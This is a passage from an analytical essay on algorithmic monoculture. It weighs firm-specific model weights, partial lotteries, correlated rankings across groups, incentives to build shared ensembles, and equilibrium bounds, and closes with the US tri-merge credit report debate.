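With equal weights, both firms rank Ben first, but with their own weights, one ranks Ana first, the other ranks Chloe first, and both rank Ben second. If each firm has one job, they hire Ana and Chloe but not Ben. Firm-specific weights therefore tend to help specialists and may hurt all-rounders.

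If the firms need the same thing, different weights only add noise. When two models measure the same quality with independent errors of equal variance, equal weights halve the error variance of a single model. Weights of 80% and 20% reduce it only to 68% of a single model's, and if the other firm uses the opposite weights, the two firms' errors have a correlation of 0.47. Both firms are less accurate than they would be with equal weights, and they get less variety than if each used a different model.

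In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain and colleagues adopt Fishkin's view that there should be many goals, many paths to them and several sources of authority over both. Firm-specific weights could provide different goals and, to some extent, different paths. But if one supplier chooses the features and trains all the models, there is still only one authority. If the supplier's model misjudges an applicant's skill, the error affects that applicant at every firm that gives weight to skill.

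### Partial lotteries

The other designs spread chances through errors or different needs, but firms can also spread them by drawing lots. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that firms often should. They start from Broome's view that someone with a slightly weaker claim still deserves some chance, and add that models' estimates of how strong each claim is are uncertain. If firms treat an uncertain ranking as final, they can all make the same mistake.

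A full lottery, weighted by the strength of people's claims, would give everyone with a claim a chance, including people with hardly any. The philosopher Brad Hooker objects that this can be very unfair, for example if a patient with a 1% chance of surviving with a donated kidney wins it over a patient with a 99% chance. A partial lottery is meant to avoid this by giving some places outright to the people with the strongest claims and drawing lots for the rest among people near the cutoff.

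In one simulation, half of the places went directly to the top-ranked people, and the rest went by weighted lottery to the next group, which had twice as many people as remaining places. With places for a quarter of people and normally distributed claims, this design reduced the expected usefulness of the selection by about 2%. It cut systemic exclusion by over 20% when there were more than two decision-makers.

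The next table shows the idea applied to the ten-firm example. All firms share the ensemble of ten models, but each holds its own draw. Each draw has two people for every place and, for simplicity, gives them equal odds.

| | Average true value of interviewees | No interview anywhere, true value 1.0 | No interview anywhere, true value 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lottery | 1.26 | 2% | 88% |
| Lottery for the last fifth of places | 1.24 | 0.2% | 58% |
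| Lottery for the last half of places | 1.16 | 0.1% | 13% |

The smaller lottery almost guarantees the strong applicant an interview, and firms lose little by it. With the larger one, firms lose about 8% of what they gain over interviewing at random. The loss in the simulation was only 2%, but that is a share of total usefulness, including what a purely random selection would have had. Applicants just inside the top quarter also lose out, because they go from a certain interview at every firm to an even chance at each.

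If each firm averages three random models, the borderline applicant, worth 0.5, gets no interview about 25% of the time, compared with about 40% under this kind of lottery when it lowers the average value to the same 1.22. But that advantage depends on the models' errors being independent. Lotteries work just as well when all the models are nearly identical, so they may be the safer choice for real models.

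The draws must also be separate. If the supplier drew lots once and sent the result to every firm, half of the people in the draw would get ten interviews and the other half none. With ten separate draws, a person entered in all of them has less than a one in a thousand chance of losing every one.

#### Drawing lots where models disagree

A firm can also use disagreement between models to decide who enters the draw. Jain, Creel and Wilson retrained a model several times on random parts of the data. They gave places to people whom every version ranked among the top candidates, then held a lottery for the remaining places among people whom only some versions ranked that highly. Each person's weight in the lottery was the share of versions that did so.

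They tested this on Swiss data about 78,294 unemployed people, where the aim was to help those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. With random forests, 64.3% of the people selected without a lottery turned out to be long-term unemployed. The figure was 64.1% when a lottery based on disagreement among the models decided about a third of the places, and 63.7% when the lottery decided the same number of places among people near the cutoff. The differences were larger for decision trees, which vary more from one version to the next. Their figures were 62.9% without a lottery, 61.5% with the lottery based on disagreement and 58.9% with the one based on closeness to the cutoff.

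This lottery works much like letting each firm pick one model at random, since in both cases a person's chance of an interview is roughly the share of models that favour them. In the ten-firm example, the applicant worth 0.5 would therefore get no interview about 10% of the time, and firms would choose about as well as they would with single models.

This lottery does not help people whom every model rejects, such as the members of a qualified group missing from the training data. Jain, Creel and Wilson propose another lottery that might reach some of them. It flags people who look unlike anyone in the data and draws lots among all of them for the places that the model would have given to flagged people. In the Swiss data, about 20% of people were flagged, but only 1–3% of the places were available for the draw, so each flagged person had a chance of roughly 1–4%. The few flagged people whom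 the model rated highly lost a guaranteed place.

Jain, Creel and Wilson suggest that a firm using a lottery may lose less accuracy than it seems to, because the apparent loss lies within the model's own margin of error. This is convincing for people whom the models cannot tell apart, but it doesn't remove the loss in the table above, where an accurate ensemble could tell many of the people in the larger draw apart. Jain and colleagues also limit the proposal to scarce goods for which people compete, and would not randomise criminal verdicts, where each defendant is owed a judgement on the facts.

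### When one group's scores are more alike

All these designs change how closely firms' rankings agree, and that agreement can differ between groups of applicants. Castera, Loiseau and Pradelski (2022) study the effects of such differences in *Correlation of rankings in matching markets* (last revised in December 2025). In their model, colleges have a fixed total number of places, and the correlation between a student's scores at different colleges depends on the student's group.

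Raising any group's correlation provably gives more students in every group their first choice. It also makes students in the group whose correlation rises more likely to go without a place, and students in other groups less likely to.

Both effects appear in a market with two equally popular colleges, two equally large groups of students, and places for half of all students. Every college scores both groups equally well on average.

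| | Students who get their first choice | Group 1 with a place | Group 2 with a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent scores for both groups | 29% | 50% | 50% |
| Independent scores for group 1, identical scores for group 2 | 38% | 62% | 38% |
| Identical scores for both groups | 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the middle row, each college accepts anyone in the top 38% of its scores. A student in group 2 who misses the cutoff at one college also misses it at the other, so only 38% of the group get a place. Students in group 1 have two separate chances, and 62% get in. When each group 2 student gets the same score at both colleges, fewer of them clear at least one cutoff, so the colleges must lower their cutoffs to fill their places. Students in group 1 benefit from the lower cutoffs and keep their second chance.

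Each college accepts both groups at the same rate, so an auditor who checked one college at a time would find nothing wrong. The gap appears only when someone follows students across colleges. A group with higher scores may still end up with fewer places if its scores are more alike from college to college.

The proofs assume that every college's cutoff falls when scores become more correlated. Castera and colleagues show that this is true for two colleges, and for any number of colleges of equal size if students' preferences are evenly spread. In tests with three colleges, the assumption failed in 38 of 324 cases, typically when one college had far more places and less demand than the others. In those cases the cutoff rose only slightly, and Castera and colleagues conclude that the general pattern still holds.

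A supplier that gives each firm different models could create this kind of gap by accident. Suppose its credit models draw on varied records for most borrowers but all rely on the same few records for recent immigrants. Most borrowers would then get something like a separate judgement from each lender, while a recent immigrant would get the same judgement from every lender. If the total amount of lending is fixed, some of the loans that other borrowers get after a first rejection would otherwise have gone to immigrants.

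## Whether firms would build and use a shared ensemble

Every design so far assumes that the separate scores are available, but someone has to collect them. Hedden and Raghavan concede that this may make an ensemble impractical. They note that a platform pooling the views of hiring managers at many firms would have to ask each manager for an opinion, which "might defeat the purpose of building an algorithm".

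Pooling human judgements can take more work than keeping them separate. With separate rankings, managers read only the applications to their own firm, whereas an ensemble needs several opinions of every applicant. Ten opinions of each of the 3.4 million people in the pymetrics records would require 34 million judgements, about eight times as many as judging each application once.

Computed scores are cheaper, because once ten vendors have built their models, running all ten on the same CV costs little. The main expenses are building the models and collecting extra inputs, such as a personality test. Hedden and Raghavan accept that two such inputs may each add so little to the other that a central designer would not collect both.

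A platform could save money by asking managers only about close cases. In the ten-firm example, about a fifth of applicants have a pooled score that differs from the cutoff by no more than two standard deviations of the ensemble's error. But the managers would then never see a good applicant whom all the models rank far too low.

### Who pays for the models

Suppose all ten firms in that example can use the ensemble, no matter who pays for its models. The table shows how much each additional model improves a firm's interview list, assuming the models' errors are independent.

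| Models in the ensemble | Average true value of interviewees | Gain to each firm from the last model | Gain to all ten firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.198 | 0.061 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 1.221 | 0.023 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 1.233 | 0.012 | 0.12 |
| 9 | 1.254 | 0.0021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 1.256 | 0.0017 | 0.017 |

Suppose a model costs as much as a gain of 0.02 is worth to one firm. Some firm will then pay for the third model, but none will pay for the fourth, even though the firms together would benefit from having nine. Applicants lose too, because an ensemble of three models rejects the applicant worth 1.0 about 15% of the time, compared with 3% for an ensemble of nine.

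Competition gives firms another reason to withhold results from a shared ensemble. Suppose each of ten equally attractive firms has a test that finds one excellent applicant whom everyone else has overlooked. A firm that keeps its result private hires that person. If it shares the result, all ten firms make an offer, and its chance of hiring the applicant falls to one in ten. When every firm shares, each can expect to hire one of the ten applicants. But a firm that withholds its result and uses everyone else's can expect to hire 1.9 of them, while the other nine can expect 0.9 each.

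The platform could admit only firms that contribute a model, but a firm could, with almost no effort, submit a slightly altered copy of the ensemble's own scores, which would add no information. Paying firms for the accuracy they add would be better in principle, but a tenth model adds so little that the platform might struggle to measure it. The models that firms are most willing to share will probably be cheap ones that use the same CVs, so the ensemble could end up with fewer models and more similar errors.

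Hedden and Raghavan reply that market forces limit the damage. If all of a firm's rivals rely on one ranking, the firm can profit by looking for good candidates whom that ranking misses. A monoculture can therefore last only if it is accurate enough that newcomers would have little advantage. This is a good reason to expect firms to look for new information, but they profit from it mainly while their rivals lack it. So competition gives firms more reason to supplement a shared ranking privately than to contribute what they find to an ensemble.

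### Choosing from a menu of rankings

Hedden and Raghavan draw support from the result by Kleinberg and colleagues that firms choosing their own rankings get at least half of the best attainable total. In that model, each firm picks one ranking from a menu. Some rankings are private, and others are common, meaning that all firms that pick the same one see the same list. The firms then hire in random order, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model. Their choices form an equilibrium if no firm would do better by switching on its own.

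The guarantee requires every ranking to be stochastically consistent. This means that when the places of all but two candidates are fixed, the ranking is at least as likely to put the better of the two higher as lower. The Mallows model meets this condition, and so do rankings based on scores with independent normal or Laplace errors.

The proof compares an equilibrium with the choices that would maximize the total value of the people hired, using the same hiring order for both. In the equilibrium, an earlier firm may have hired some of the people whom a later firm would have hired under the best choices.

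- If the people already taken are worth at least 50, the equilibrium total is at least 50, because they are all among its hires.
- Otherwise, people worth more than 50 are still available when their firm's turn comes. Each firm could switch to the ranking it would have used under the best choices, and would then get the same person or someone higher on that ranking. Stochastic consistency ensures that the higher name is worth at least as much on average. Since no firm gains by switching in an equilibrium, the firms' existing hires must already be worth more than 50.

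Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the bound cannot be improved for large numbers of firms. In a version of their example with ten firms and 1,024 candidates, one candidate is worth 1, another is worth 0.8 and the rest are worth nothing. One shared ranking puts the best candidate first and orders everyone else at random. Another shared ranking puts both valuable candidates at random positions in its top ten. If all firms use the second ranking, they hire both, for a total value of 1.8.

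But suppose all firms use the first ranking. Each then has a one-in-ten chance of getting the best candidate, so its hire is worth about 0.10 on average. A firm that switched to the second ranking would get about 0.098, so no firm switches, and the total stays close to 1. Both rankings are shared, so the loss comes from firms choosing the wrong shared ranking. In the same way, firms might not use an ensemble that would serve them better as a group.

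#### Biased rankings

If rankings can be biased without limit, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. Kleinberg and colleagues have a separate bound for limited bias. If the correct order of any two candidates is always at least 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong order, with the other candidates' places fixed as before, then:

best total / equilibrium total ≤ 1 + 1/(1 − δ)²

Suppose the most biased ranking puts a stronger older applicant below a weaker younger one five times in nine. The correct order is then 0.8 times as likely as the wrong one, so δ is 0.2 and the firms get at least 39% of the best total. If δ is 0.5, the guarantee falls to 20%. These figures are worst cases, and the losses in the earlier two-firm examples were only a few percent.

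#### Why the result does not settle the matter

Hedden and Raghavan conclude that giving firms the option of a shared ranking can do only modest harm. However, their theorem measures the loss against the best choice from the rankings already available, so if firms never pay to build an ensemble, its absence does not count as a loss. Their model also treats rankings as free, which leaves out the problem of who pays for them. And each firm in the model uses only one ranking, whereas a real firm could combine the ensemble's list with its own test.

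The theorem also assumes that the rankings firms can choose from are independent once the candidates' true values are fixed. An ensemble does not meet this condition if firms can also choose the models it was built from. Suppose a firm uses its own model while its rivals use an ensemble that includes that model. If the model overrates someone, the ensemble is more likely to overrate that person too, so the rivals' hires are correlated with the errors in the firm's own ranking. The proof does not cover this case, though a similar guarantee may still hold.

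### When firms depart from the list

Even a free and accurate ensemble could disappoint firms if they all start at the top of its list. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, discussed earlier for its model of limited interviews, also analyzes how firms would act if they took their rivals into account.

Suppose two firms can each interview 35% of applicants. As before, an applicant's score is their chance of passing, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and an applicant passes at both firms or at neither. If both firms interview the top 35%, together they hire 29% of all applicants. In one equilibrium, both firms interview everyone scoring above about 0.87 and split those scoring between about 0.43 and 0.87. A firm gains as much from interviewing an applicant at 0.43 whom the other firm doesn't interview as from interviewing one at 0.87 whom it does, because it would win the stronger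 applicant only half of the time.

The firms now hire 41% of applicants, and 57% get at least one interview, up from 35%. A planner who controlled both firms would interview each of the top 70% once and hire about 46% of all applicants. In all the paper's numerical tests, a planner could have increased hiring by less than 15% over what the firms achieved themselves.

A firm's best plan might be to interview the top tenth and third tenth of applicants but skip the second tenth, because its rivals are already interviewing that group. Firms that take their rivals' choices into account can therefore spread interviews across more applicants even when they all use the same ranking.

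In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, by contrast, firms have no reason to skip names. If only the rankings distinguish the candidates in advance, a firm cannot do better than to hire the top remaining candidate, even if it knows which rankings earlier firms used. The results differ because firms in that model hire in turn and can see who is left, whereas firms that compete for interviews choose at the same time and may choose the same candidate.

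A firm that relies on its own past results will be slow to learn where it competes with rivals for the same applicants. Suppose a firm can hire 10% of the people it interviews from one group and 15% from another. It has to interview 80 people from each group to identify the better one with 80% reliability, and 254 from each for 95% reliability. Its rivals may also change their plans in the meantime. The paper therefore recommends that the platform tell firms how much competition there is for each applicant. A platform running a shared ensemble could do this if firms reported whom they planned to interview.

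Without this information, wasted interviews could use up much of what firms save by sharing a ranking. If firms keep adding interviews until they reach a modest hiring target, ten firms that all start from the top of the list need ten times as many interviews as ten firms that divide it. The problem is probably smaller in practice than in the model, because real firms can often hold another round of interviews, and firms that prefer graduates of different colleges may interview different candidates without coordinating.

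### Credit scores from three bureaus

US mortgage lending already combines information from several suppliers for many decision-makers. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, require a credit report that merges the records of three bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Each bureau's records produce a separate score. Until recently, all three scores had to come from the same formula, Classic FICO. Fannie Mae's *Announcement SEL-2026-04* (2026) added VantageScore 4.0, with FICO 10T to follow, but kept the three-bureau report. By September 2026, 37% of applications in Fannie Mae's system included a VantageScore 4.0 score (Bolivar, 2026, *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*).

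Under any one formula, the three scores differ only because the bureaus' records differ. If one bureau still lists a debt that the borrower has repaid, the mistake has little effect on a lender that uses the middle score. But if the formula gives too little weight to regular rent payments, all three scores are too low at every lender that uses it. An earlier federal plan would have combined formulas as well, by requiring scores from both new formulas at each of two bureaus. The current rules let lenders choose a formula instead.

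In the mortgage system, lenders use shared records but do not have to tell rivals what their own underwriters think of a borrower, so they can keep any private insight. The bureaus have a reason to supply their records because lenders pay for the reports. An ensemble of vendors' models could work similarly, but one that pooled hiring managers' opinions would also have to give firms a reason to share their private judgements.

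Even with paid suppliers, lenders want to buy less information. A lender that sells a loan usually passes on most of the risk of default, but the lender or the borrower still has to pay for the reports. The Mortgage Bankers Association (MBA) has asked the regulator to let lenders use only one report if the first shows a score of at least 700. Yet credit information makes up less than 1% of closing costs, according to an industry representative quoted in National Mortgage News' *Fannie, Freddie add VantageScore, keep tri-merge*.

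Adding a second report seems to help more than adding a third. *Records Released Under FOIA Add to Tri-Merge Debate* (Hollier, 2026) reported that in 2022 both companies judged a single report inferior to either two or three. The Federal Housing Finance Agency, which regulates them, then decided to require only two. Its inspector general found that the agency had support for this decision and had considered the risks. Similarly, under the earlier variance formula, a third source reduces the error variance by only a third as much as the second if the sources are equally accurate and every pair has the same error correlation.

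A small average effect can still matter a lot to some borrowers. *Trouble Ahead for Move to Bi-Merge Credit Score Process* (Hollier, 2023) reports TransUnion's estimate that two million eligible borrowers would no longer qualify under a two-bureau system. TransUnion sells credit reports, so it has an interest in keeping the three-bureau requirement. *Pennymac adopts VantageScore as bi-merge debate heats up* (Finkelstein, 2026) reports that Bank of America Securities found that using two bureaus raises consumers' scores under either formula. Both could be right, because dropping a bureau might raise most people's scores and still remove the records that made others eligible.

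Requiring all three reports prevents lenders from dropping any of them, but gives the bureaus less reason to keep prices down, since lenders must buy from each one. The regulator's director, Bill Pulte, has called the bureaus "cartel-like" (Sinnock 2026, *Pulte*). Their trade group replies that the bureaus operate legally and that three reports protect the industry.

The agency had planned to move to two reports in late 2025, but it shelved the plan when its previous director left in January of that year. Many in the industry thought Pulte might revive it at a conference in October 2026, but he cancelled his appearance (Baynes, 2026, *Pulte bows out of hotly anticipated MBA Annual appearance*). The three-bureau requirement was still in place then. The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, had also decided in May to keep the requirement for its own loans (National Mortgage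 Professional, 2026, *FHA Keeps Tri-Merge Credit Reports While Expanding Approved Scoring Models*).
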